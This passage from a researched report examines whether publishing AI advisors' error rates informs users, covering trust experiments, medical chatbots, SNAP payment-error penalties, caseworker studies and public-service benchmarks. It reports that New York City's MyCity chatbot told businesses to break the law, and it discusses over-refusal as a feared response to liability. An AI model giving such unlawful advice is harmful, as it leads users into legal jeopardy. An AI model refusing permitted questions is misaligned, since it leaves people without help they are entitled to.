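Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. People who get such advice learn where else to go, but not how often answers like the one they received are wrong. Newer models still show some caution. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models and found that many gave lay users hedged, simplified advice and gave clinicians something closer to a colleague's consultation. Both teams queried the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any fixed warning that an app displays.

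None of these disclaimers includes an error rate, but many users say they want something similar. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% thought the same for legal advice. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, at the time.

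The same team showed mock-ups of a chat with "85%" printed under an answer to eight users, who disagreed about what it meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during their interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the belief that the system has already checked is dangerous because it leads users to treat a warning as a reason to check less.

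An accuracy figure can also mislead people who understand it. *Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services* (Chia, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was right in 94.6% of 16,636 cases. Only 898 of the cases were positive, and the model found one of them. The example comes from outside medicine, but a screening app with those results could truthfully advertise 94.6% accuracy while missing 897 of the 898 people who had the disease.

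Asking people whether a warning influenced them is a poor way to find out. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. They rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one. One respondent said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits, but the study is much too small to show how often that happens.

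### Whether users agree once they know

A French experiment comes closer to measuring agreement. *Does improving diagnostic accuracy increase artificial intelligence adoption?* (Hswen, Rafaï and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,017 adults chosen to resemble the French population. Respondents imagined taking a test for their ten-year risk of a neurodegenerative disease, such as Alzheimer's. In 3,225 choices, the options were a laboratory saliva test and an AI. One version of the AI used only health records, and another also used consumer data from mobile devices. The researchers varied sensitivity and specificity at random. The table shows how often respondents chose the AI.

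| Sensitivity of the AI | Both versions together | Health records only | Health records and consumer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 37% | 33% |
| 70% | 32% | 44% | 26% |
| 95% | 49% | 59% | 30% |

Respondents appear to have ignored the difference between 60% and 70% only because the figures combine the two versions. Acceptance of the AI that used only health records rose at each step. Acceptance of the version with consumer data never exceeded a third however many cases it caught, although it reached 42% when specificity was 95%. Many who turned it down probably objected to the use of their data, and a lower error rate would do little to change their minds.

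Hswen and colleagues conclude that AI tools must reach 95% accuracy to win meaningful acceptance. Their experiment doesn't establish that threshold, because it tested nothing between 70% and 95%, and four in ten respondents still refused the more popular version at 95%. No respondents took a test, and the alternative to AI was a saliva test, which is easy to accept. The researchers note that AI might have done better against a brain scan or a spinal fluid sample.

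Someone can also agree to a test without knowing what its result will mean. Suppose that 7% of the people tested will develop the disease, roughly the researchers' figure for people over 65. Out of 1,000 people, a test with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity correctly flags about 67 of the 70 who will develop the disease and wrongly flags 372 others. Only about 15% of the people flagged would develop the disease, and few of those who found the 95% figure reassuring probably expected that.

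People may also refuse a system that they know to be better. Filiz, Judek and colleagues, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, told 143 German students that an algorithm would succeed at a task 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time. Students chose one, then drew a card with the matching odds of success and earned €4 if it was a winning card. Choosing the human therefore cost them 40 cents on average. Each student saw one of six tasks. Of those given a serious task (driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files), 49% chose the human, compared with 29% of those given a trivial one (matchmaking, picking recipes or forecasting the weather).

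Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy, because people avoid the algorithm most where avoiding it does the most damage. Their sample is small, their serious tasks differ from the trivial ones in more than seriousness, and in an earlier study they cite, the size of the consequences made no difference. The students also risked only €4, so some may have been expressing how they would want a hospital to treat a real patient. But the students knew both success rates exactly and had little reason to doubt them, and half of those with a serious task still turned down the better option. A developer who publishes a low error rate can't count on people accepting it.

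### What happens after users see an error

The students in that experiment had only heard about errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm make them. Participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, and then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

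In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, 2019), participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. They trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but this effect depended on how accurate they then observed the model to be. Both studies used systems that gave predictions without explanations, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that explains its answers.

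Warren and colleagues found something similar with chatbots in an experiment with 5,151 American users. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and answer, usually with an indication of confidence or sources. These indicators had small effects on trust, and the effects disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Among participants who had seen an indication of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had been marked as highly confident.

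Someone who has really accepted a 5% error rate should expect an occasional wrong answer. If errors are independent, about 40% of users will get at least one wrong answer to their first ten questions. If most of them then abandon the advisor, they perhaps didn't take the number seriously when they agreed to it. Surveys and consent screens record what people agree to before they encounter an error, so they are a weak guide to what people will accept afterwards.

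This assumes that users find out about the error. When they don't, they tend to keep following bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, received AI advice on five of them and then answered again. For some participants, the AI argued for the right answer in the first four rounds. For others, it argued for the wrong answer every time, and a third group received a mixture. When participants learned the correct answer after each round, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

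Feedback did not always protect them. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure about. Students whose advisor had been wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer 61% of the time. They had noticed its record, because in a survey afterwards they rated it as wrong much more often than students with a helpful advisor rated theirs. Knowing that an advisor is unreliable evidently doesn't stop people from finding its next argument convincing.

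### Whether disclosure makes reliance wiser

The students in that first experiment had also read a general warning that "the advisor may not always be correct" and had been told to think critically. The warning plainly wasn't enough, though nobody can tell how much it helped because every student received it. Jones and colleagues add that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the system's stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments varied the observed accuracy. How far a stated error rate would protect people from a persuasive chatbot is therefore still largely unknown. This is a large gap, because many people who propose disclosure have in mind publishing an error rate.

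Without a warning, lay readers are bad at spotting doubtful medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on an online health platform and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. Lay readers then saw a mix of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers in three experiments with about 100 people each.

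Readers correctly identified whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow them. Some of these AI answers were doubtful rather than false, because an answer could count as low-accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe". Readers also found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', some of which look hurried. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but patients are unlikely to find the remaining ones easier to spot.

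People have more trouble telling when an AI is wrong if the question is hard. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who saw an AI's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so these rates aren't typical. But people often consult an advisor about things their own instincts get wrong.

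### A general warning, an average rate or a warning on the answer

Most users check some of what a chatbot tells them. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Both could be true of a person who checks one answer in ten. A useful warning would direct users' limited checking to the answers most likely to be wrong.

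If the invented advisor answers all 1,000 questions, it gets about 110 wrong. A general warning that it may make mistakes and an average error rate of 11% both apply equally to every answer, so neither helps users choose which answers to check. Users with time to check 150 would have to pick them at random, and would find about 16 of the errors. If the advisor marked the 150 answers in which it was only 60% confident, checking those would find 60.

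An average rate is more useful earlier, when someone is deciding which advisor to use or whether to use one. But it may be badly wrong for that person. If an advisor gives wrong answers to 4% of questions from England and 14% of those from Scotland, and nine in ten questions come from England, its average error rate is 5%. A Scottish user who accepts that rate faces one nearly three times as high.

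In theory, then, a warning on the particular answer is the best guide to what to check, but experiments with people are less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, randomly assigned 400 people to four versions of advice from GPT-4o. The first group saw plain advice, and the second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third saw the words the model was uncertain about highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument without its conclusion, which they had to work out themselves. Everyone answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, read the advice, which was wrong about half the time, and answered again. The table covers the cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

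| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a general disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the conclusion left out | 58% | 63% |

The general disclaimer did best, since only it improved both columns, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Bo and colleagues combined the two columns into a single measure of appropriate reliance. The disclaimer's improvement on this measure was the only statistically significant one in twelve comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. In a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, no version clearly improved the measure. Participants saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may not last. Somebody who asks a chatbot about their diabetes every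 day will see it hundreds of times.

Highlighting mostly made people more sceptical of all the advice. That helps when half the advice is wrong, but a real advisor should be right much more often. By the figures in the table, highlighting leads to more good decisions than plain advice only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of the cases where it and the user disagree. Above that, the right answers people reject outnumber the wrong ones they catch. The drop from 66% to 52% could be due to chance, and people might be less suspicious of an advisor that was usually right. Even so, a clinic shouldn't assume its patients will be better off just because a warning reduces belief in wrong answers.

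The experiment by Warren and colleagues tested warnings on whole answers rather than single words. One question asked for the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure medicine. The right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Some participants saw high or low confidence shown as a label or percentage, and others saw it stated in a sentence. Across all topics, people rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even the low-confidence answers scored well above the middle of the scale. But participants were judging a screenshot, and a patient about to take a tablet might pay more attention.

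People may respond more when the warning gives them a reason to doubt the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment with test questions in which an assistant running on the language model Llama 3.1 adapted to how much each user trusted it. When trust was high, the assistant showed an argument for a different answer, and the share of wrong advice that those users followed fell from 56% to 42%. When trust was low, it showed an argument for its own answer, and the share of right advice that those users rejected fell from 65% to 44%. These are large effects, but the method requires measuring how much the user trusts the assistant, and a commercial developer may not want its product to argue against its own answers.

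### Whether agreement makes the remaining errors fair

If a patient understood an AI advisor's risk of error, agreed to it, used the advisor sensibly and was then harmed by a wrong answer, would the patient have a fair complaint? Chia and colleagues think a company that sells diagnoses directly to consumers is doing a doctor's job, so it should tell them about risk as a doctor must. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a doctor's duty to warn covered a 1 in 14,000 risk of blindness from surgery, because the patient had shown that she was particularly afraid of it. A standard warning in small print wouldn't meet that duty.

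Chia and colleagues argue that a company may offer a worse service than a doctor's if the consumer understands that it is worse and accepts it. An app can be cheaper and easier to reach, and the alternative may be no care at all. Users' agreement can make some errors fair, but only within limits that the company has to respect first. The service must reach a reasonable standard before it goes on sale, and it should decline to answer when its uncertainty is too high. The company should tell users how accurate the service is for people like them, in age or skin tone for example, and let them decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. Chia and colleagues call this "Precision Consent" and accept that it is still a theoretical proposal.

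Chia and colleagues' main example is DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions that Google launched in 2021 and withdrew in 2024. On the app's website, Google warned prominently that it did not provide a diagnosis, but also invited people to upload photographs so that it could help identify their condition. In its launch announcement, Google compared the system's accuracy with that of dermatologists. Chia and colleagues argue that some consumers would have taken the result as a diagnosis despite the warning. They cite a pilot study of an AI app in which 54% of patients with a harmless spot and a low-risk result would have cancelled their doctor's appointment.

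The DermAssist results also show a weakness in their proposal. They expect a personalised accuracy figure to be lower for people who are rare in the training data. In the table they reproduce, this is true for the few patients with the palest skin, but not for those with brown or black skin. The app's first suggestion was right for 84% of patients with brown skin, slightly more than for the much larger groups with lighter skin. For the darkest skin the figure was 100%, but the test included only one such patient. Accuracy is much less certain for small groups, and one right answer out of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy as low as 5%. The company would therefore have to report the lower end of the plausible range, or say that it doesn't know, because otherwise the people with most reason to worry could see the most reassuring number.

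A lack of alternatives does not always make consent worthless, though critics object that consent means little when people have no alternative or don't understand the risk. A patient with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, but the patient's agreement still counts because the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis and is offering the best treatment available. A person with no doctor within reach can likewise agree to use an imperfect chatbot. This reasoning does not apply when the organisation offering the chatbot has taken the alternative away. If a clinic replaces its nurses' telephone line with a chatbot, the fact that every patient clicked "I accept" shows only that they preferred the chatbot to nothing.

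The objection that users don't understand the error rate is harder to answer. A patient who thinks "85%" means the system has double-checked its answer has not agreed to a 15% chance of error. Chia and colleagues compare judging an AI's accuracy to reading clinical trial reports and deciding for oneself which drug to take, which nobody expects of patients.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that hiding the rate is worse, because it leaves the same errors in place and takes away users' chance to compare advisors, check the answer or go elsewhere. A published rate can also help people who never read it, because doctors, journalists and rival companies may read it and warn others. This is a good argument for publishing error rates if they are accurate, and Texas disputed the accuracy of the rate Pieces published. But the argument doesn't show that a user who clicked past the figure has accepted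 the harm.

A user who knowingly accepts harmful errors in 4 of every 1,000 answers hasn't released the developer from running a 5-cent check that would reduce them to 1, just as a patient who accepts the risk of infection from an operation hasn't excused the surgeon from washing. Sometimes the person who agrees isn't the one who suffers, as when a parent accepts the error rate and a child takes the dose. And if courts gave warnings as much weight in other cases as the judge did in *Walters*, disclosure could lead to more errors, because a developer could post a warning instead of paying for the check.

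### A trial in real use

None of these experiments followed people who brought their own problem to an advisor, knew its measured error rate and could easily have gone elsewhere. A health service could run a trial that did, randomly assigning patients to one of two versions of an advisor, with confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. In the invented example, those thresholds give 6% and 2% wrong answers, and the more cautious version declines more questions. The service would tell a random half of each group their version's error rate and give everyone an equally quick way to speak to a nurse instead. Both versions would have to be good enough to offer to patients.

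If disclosing the error rate informs patients' choices, more patients using the version with more errors should choose the nurse when they are shown the rate than when they aren't. The comparison needs patients who aren't shown the rate because the cautious version will send more people to the nurse anyway by declining to answer. A week later, researchers would ask patients what the rate was and what they thought it meant. Clinicians would grade the AI's answers without knowing which patients had seen the rate, so that researchers could find out how often each group followed right and wrong answers.

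Grading the answers would take the most work. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% in how often people follow wrong answers, researchers usually need about 385 wrong answers in each group. Getting that many takes about 6,400 answers per group at an error rate of 6%, and about 19,000 at 2%. All four groups together would need around 51,000 answers, which would take more than 8,500 hours to grade at ten minutes each. Laboratory researchers need far fewer because they make half of the answers wrong, which a clinic could not do to its patients.

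The trial should last several months, so that the warning becomes as familiar as it would in ordinary use. Another group could see warnings only on doubtful answers, so that researchers can compare these with a warning that gives the average error rate. The graders would also have to tell patients about wrong answers as soon as they found them. Researchers could then ask those patients whether they would use the advisor again and whether they thought it was fair that they had borne the risk. They could compare the replies of patients who had known the error rate with those of patients who hadn't.

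## Public benefits, where claimants cannot choose their advisor

A patient who distrusts a hospital's chatbot can often ask another doctor, and a client can change solicitors, but a family that needs help to buy food has to apply to one agency. That agency interprets and explains the rules, decides the claim and usually hears the first appeal. If its AI advisor wrongly says that the family doesn't qualify, the family may go hungry. If it wrongly says that cash gifts from relatives don't count as income, the family may receive too much and have to repay the excess.

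Every view of who should set the tolerable error rate has a problem when claimants can't choose their advisor. Most people who give benefits advice don't belong to a licensed profession that could discipline them. A claimant can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion but can't take the claim to a competitor, so the agency loses no customers when it gives bad advice. Claimants can't meaningfully consent to an error rate if the agency has left them no other way to get advice. A public authority could set the rate, but here the authority also runs the advisor, and it may save money when people don't claim.

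### When official advice is wrong

Charles Richmond, a former US Navy welder, received a federal disability pension for impaired eyesight that would stop if he earned too much. In 1986 he had the chance to earn extra money as a school bus driver, so he asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn. They gave him a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier. He earned more than the new rule allowed and lost six months of payments, worth nearly $4,000.

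In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment, and Congress had not authorised a pension for someone who earned as much as he did. Wrong advice from a federal official therefore generally doesn't entitle claimants to money that the statute denies them, and they bear the cost of the error.

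Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, also gave a practical reason. If the government had to pay for its employees' mistakes, it might restrict what they could say, and the public would get less advice instead of better advice. Critics of chatbot liability likewise warn that developers will make their systems refuse too often. The worry is reasonable when thousands of employees each answer in their own words, but it is weaker for a chatbot, because an agency can test the chatbot on each subject and make it more cautious only where it does badly.

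The rule also removes the incentive that Hand's formula relies on. A 5-cent check could prevent $1.50 of harm per answer from the hypothetical benefits advisor, but an agency that never pays for the harm saves nothing by buying the check. Food assistance claimants can even end up in debt because of the agency's mistake. A state that finds it has paid a household the wrong amount must make up an underpayment or recover an overpayment, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*.

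Congress can make exceptions for claimants who lose benefits because an official misinformed them. In 1974 a Social Security official wrongly told Ann Hansen that she didn't qualify for a benefit. She left without applying and lost part of the money, and the Supreme Court upheld the loss in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). Congress later changed the Social Security law so that someone who fails to apply because of such misinformation can count as having applied on the day they were misinformed. The provision refers to misinformation from an "officer or employee", and a chatbot is neither, so a claimant misled by a chatbot might need a generous reading of the provision or a new law.

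### A 6% limit on payment errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, is the largest US food assistance programme. States run it, and the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Congress requires a yearly measure of how accurately states pay them, and a 2025 law turned that measure into something close to the published limit Levy and Perl want for AI.

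The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits paid, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. The rate is based on dollars, so one $600 error counts as much as ten $60 errors, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* from APHSA, which represents state human services agencies. Each month, states review a random sample of households that receive benefits, about 50,000 a year in total. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then checks about half of those reviews.

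Small errors don't count toward a state's error rate. USDA lists the cut-off as $57 a month in fiscal 2025 and $58 in fiscal 2026. Suppose a household should have received $300 in a month in fiscal 2025. A payment of $250 would count as no error, but a payment of $230 would count as a $70 error. The cut-off doesn't apply if the household wasn't eligible at all. It was only $5 until 1999, and since 2015 it has risen with the price of a basic diet. An underpayment of $57 every month would cost a family $684 a year without being counted.

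The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments, according to USDA (2026). Under the 2025 law, a state with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of its benefits:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The charges begin on 1 October 2027 for most of the states that owe them. For the first year, a state can use its error rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026, according to Grocery Dive, a trade publication. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states already have rates low enough to owe nothing. APHSA (2026) counts 36 agencies that may have to pay and 7 that qualify for a delay.

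The delay goes to the states with the highest error rates. A state with a rate of at least 13.33% in fiscal 2025 won't have to contribute until fiscal 2029, according to *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the cost shift. A state at 12% could therefore owe 15% of its benefit costs a year before a state at 14% owes anything. The federal government has also cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, which leaves states less money to reduce errors and probably makes cheap AI tools more tempting.

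The audit is also too imprecise for such narrow bands. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) puts the standard error of a state's rate at about 1.1 percentage points. A state whose true rate is 7% would have about an 18% chance of measuring below 6% and the same chance of measuring 8% or more. If it pays out $2 billion a year in benefits, luck alone could make its bill zero, $100 million or $200 million. The Hamilton Project, which published the article, notes that a measured rate of 8.5% can't be reliably distinguished from 7.1%, although a state measured at 8.5% pays twice as much.

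### Errors that the payment rate leaves out

The SNAP limit has much of what supporters of a public limit ask for. Congress chose the number openly, auditors work from a random sample, and exceeding the limit has consequences. But the limit covers only wrong payments, and an advisor can do a great deal of harm without causing one.

Reviewers sample participating households, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) describes. The sample therefore excludes a mother who never applies because a chatbot wrongly told her that she earns too much, as well as an applicant whom the agency wrongly refuses. A separate federal audit covers refusals, but a bad result there doesn't make a state share the cost of benefits. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. That figure probably includes denials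 with faulty procedures, such as a defective notice, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the people refused were eligible.

Some wrong advice does show up in the payment error rate. If a chatbot says that a cash gift needn't be reported and the household leaves it out, a reviewer may find an overpayment. But the file will show that the household failed to report income, and nobody will trace the error to the chatbot unless someone kept the conversation.

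The rate leaves out people who get nothing, so a state can lower it by turning eligible people away. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $200 a month each and makes $16,000 in errors, a rate of 8%. Half of that $16,000 comes from 100 households with irregular earnings, which are hard to calculate. If the state wrongly refuses 60 of those 100, payments fall by $12,000 and errors by $4,800. The rate drops to just under 6%, and the state owes nothing. A chatbot that discourages people with complicated incomes from applying would have the same effect, even if no official intended it.

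The federal government has paid for SNAP benefits, so states have had little to gain financially from benefits going unclaimed. From October 2027, a state that must pay 15% of benefit costs will save 15 cents for every dollar that an eligible family doesn't claim.

### What caseworkers do with a chatbot's answers

Many claimants get help from caseworkers at charities, who can consult a chatbot and pass on what it says. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caseworkers catch a chatbot's mistakes. The 125 participants worked at non-profits in Los Angeles and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on common errors in federal audit data, and two specialists confirmed each answer.

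A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that each chatbot was right on a fixed share of the questions, from 53% to 100% depending on the person. The results remain useful as models improve because they describe how people respond to a chatbot of a given accuracy.

Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. The score was 57% with the weakest chatbots (53% to 73% accurate), 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with the best ones (96% to 100% accurate). The gains levelled off because caseworkers kept rejecting right answers, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On the hardest questions, caseworkers got only 65% right even when every suggestion was correct.

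Caseworkers also followed wrong suggestions, because they could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers compared answers to 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen one. The table separates these questions by difficulty.

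| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Gosciak and colleagues call this a fall of about two-thirds, but it is closer to 60%. The result is based on only four questions.

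The last column follows from the others. If caseworkers score *a* after a right suggestion, *b* after a wrong one and *u* with none, a chatbot that is right with probability *q* helps them when *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *u*, which means

*q* > (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would therefore help with the hard questions and do harm on the easy ones. To set a single limit on false statements, an agency would have to know which questions its caseworkers ask.

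Limiting the chatbot's error rate also does not limit the error rate of the advice claimants receive. Caseworkers using the best chatbots, which were wrong at most 4% of the time, still got 24% of the questions wrong. At least 19 of those percentage points came from caseworkers rejecting a correct suggestion. Tajima's model for nurses leaves out this kind of mistake, because in it a nurse who overrules the AI is always right. An agency that wants claimants to hear the right answer 90% of the time has to measure the answers caseworkers give them.

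Real conversations may go worse than the experiment, because the researchers selected the best suggestions they could and caseworkers didn't have to write their own prompts. The chatbot that inspired the experiment, made by the company Nava, was right on 85% of a sample of multiple-choice questions but only 76% of the same questions in open-ended form. But the questions were deliberately difficult, and caseworkers said that only about half resembled their daily work. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65% of those with access used it, and use declined over time, so a tool can also fail to improve advice because people stop using it.

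### Tests of chatbots on benefit rules

People without a caseworker rely on the chatbot directly. The broadest attempt to measure how well this works is the Open Data Institute's test of answers about British public services, which produced the wrong advice on Guardian's Allowance. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* says the test drew on more than 22,000 prompts, but that is the size of the dataset. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models answered 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models answered 500.

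A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from gov.uk pages. Another model split each chatbot's answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports with the share of the reference's facts that the answer covers. If an answer makes 10 claims, and 6 of them match 6 of the reference's 8 facts, the shares are 60% and 75%, and the score is 0.67. A true claim that isn't in the reference lowers the score, so an answer can score low without containing a false statement.

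ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so the worse half of its answers averaged at most about 0.66. It declined to answer only one question in 500. No model declined more than 1.4% of questions when it had no examples to follow. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so most models' refusal rates can't be distinguished from zero. The chatbot would seldom have told a claimant with an unusual case that it couldn't answer reliably.

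Majithia and colleagues treat gov.uk as the only authoritative source. That makes grading easier, but it lets the government define the right answer. If a gov.uk page left out an exception that helps claimants, a chatbot that mentioned the exception would lose marks.

An American benchmark, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), relies on outside specialists instead. First published in June, it contains 459 questions about SNAP from every state, Guam and the Virgin Islands. For each question, SNAP policy specialists checked a list of about seven things a good answer should include. In the main test, a model can search the web and ask follow-up questions of another model that plays the claimant.

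In June, the best model met 68.1% of the criteria. By 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9% and Wonder Full with 73.8%. A response that leaves out one useful warning loses a point even if everything in it is true, so these scores are not shares of correct answers. The AI judge agreed with the specialists on only 80.6% of the criteria they compared. When it was wrong, it was usually too strict, so the real scores may be somewhat higher.

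How people use a chatbot matters as much as which one they choose. Models met 28% of the criteria on average when they had to answer at once without searching. Web search alone raised this to 33%, follow-up questions alone to 53%, and both together to 58%. Someone who types one question and reads one answer may therefore get much worse advice than the leaderboard suggests.

Agencies cause some of the difficulty. In a sample conversation that Vals AI published, a claimant asked how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri. The model found two possible rules but no public page showing which one Missouri used, and reported that the state's policy memos were behind a password. It advised the claimant to plan for the stricter rule, which was correct according to the specialists' notes. Missouri could have prevented the uncertainty by publishing the rule.

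Vals AI concludes that the models fall well short of the accuracy needed to answer SNAP questions unsupervised, but it doesn't say what accuracy would be enough.

### A trial in Colorado

An agency also needs a fair comparison to know whether AI improves its work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues evaluated an unemployment insurance tool that the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department worked on with Stanford researchers. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the tool drafts questions for the official who decides the claim. A missed question can lead to a wrong decision. The tool doesn't advise claimants.

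Eight officials worked on past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 sets of questions. Six reviewers from the agency compared the sets without knowing which ones the AI had helped write. All eight officials said the tool was useful. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to those the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, although this is based on only 90 comparisons.

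Many agencies would have bought the tool on that evidence alone, but the officials did just as well without it during the trial. The tool saved them an average of 4 seconds per claim, which could be chance, and reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. The questions officials wrote unaided in the trial also beat the original questions, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been unusually skilled, had more time or taken more care because they knew someone was watching. Comparing the tool's results only with past records would have made the AI seem responsible for an improvement that came mostly from the conditions of the trial. The tool did seem to help two officials whose questions had been weaker than their colleagues', so it might be more useful to new staff.

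### Who decided that MyCity and GOV.UK Chat were good enough

New York City's MyCity chatbot advised business owners rather than benefit claimants, but it shows how a government can judge its own advisor. In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and The City found that the chatbot told businesses to break the law. The city left it on its official website (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams admitted it had problems and said it needed real-world use to improve. The site began telling visitors not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

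Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would shut down the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable", according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business*. He was discussing a $12 billion budget gap and said that the chatbot cost about half a million dollars. His office didn't yet have a date for removing it, The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports. Adams had tolerated the chatbot's errors, and neither mayor appears to have named an error rate that would have changed his mind. The new mayor did give voters a different decision, as supporters of public limits would hope, but almost two years after journalists had exposed the problem.

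Britain's GOV.UK Chat had much more testing. The Government Digital Service built it to answer questions using the guidance on gov.uk, which the service runs. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the tool answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to the service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false.

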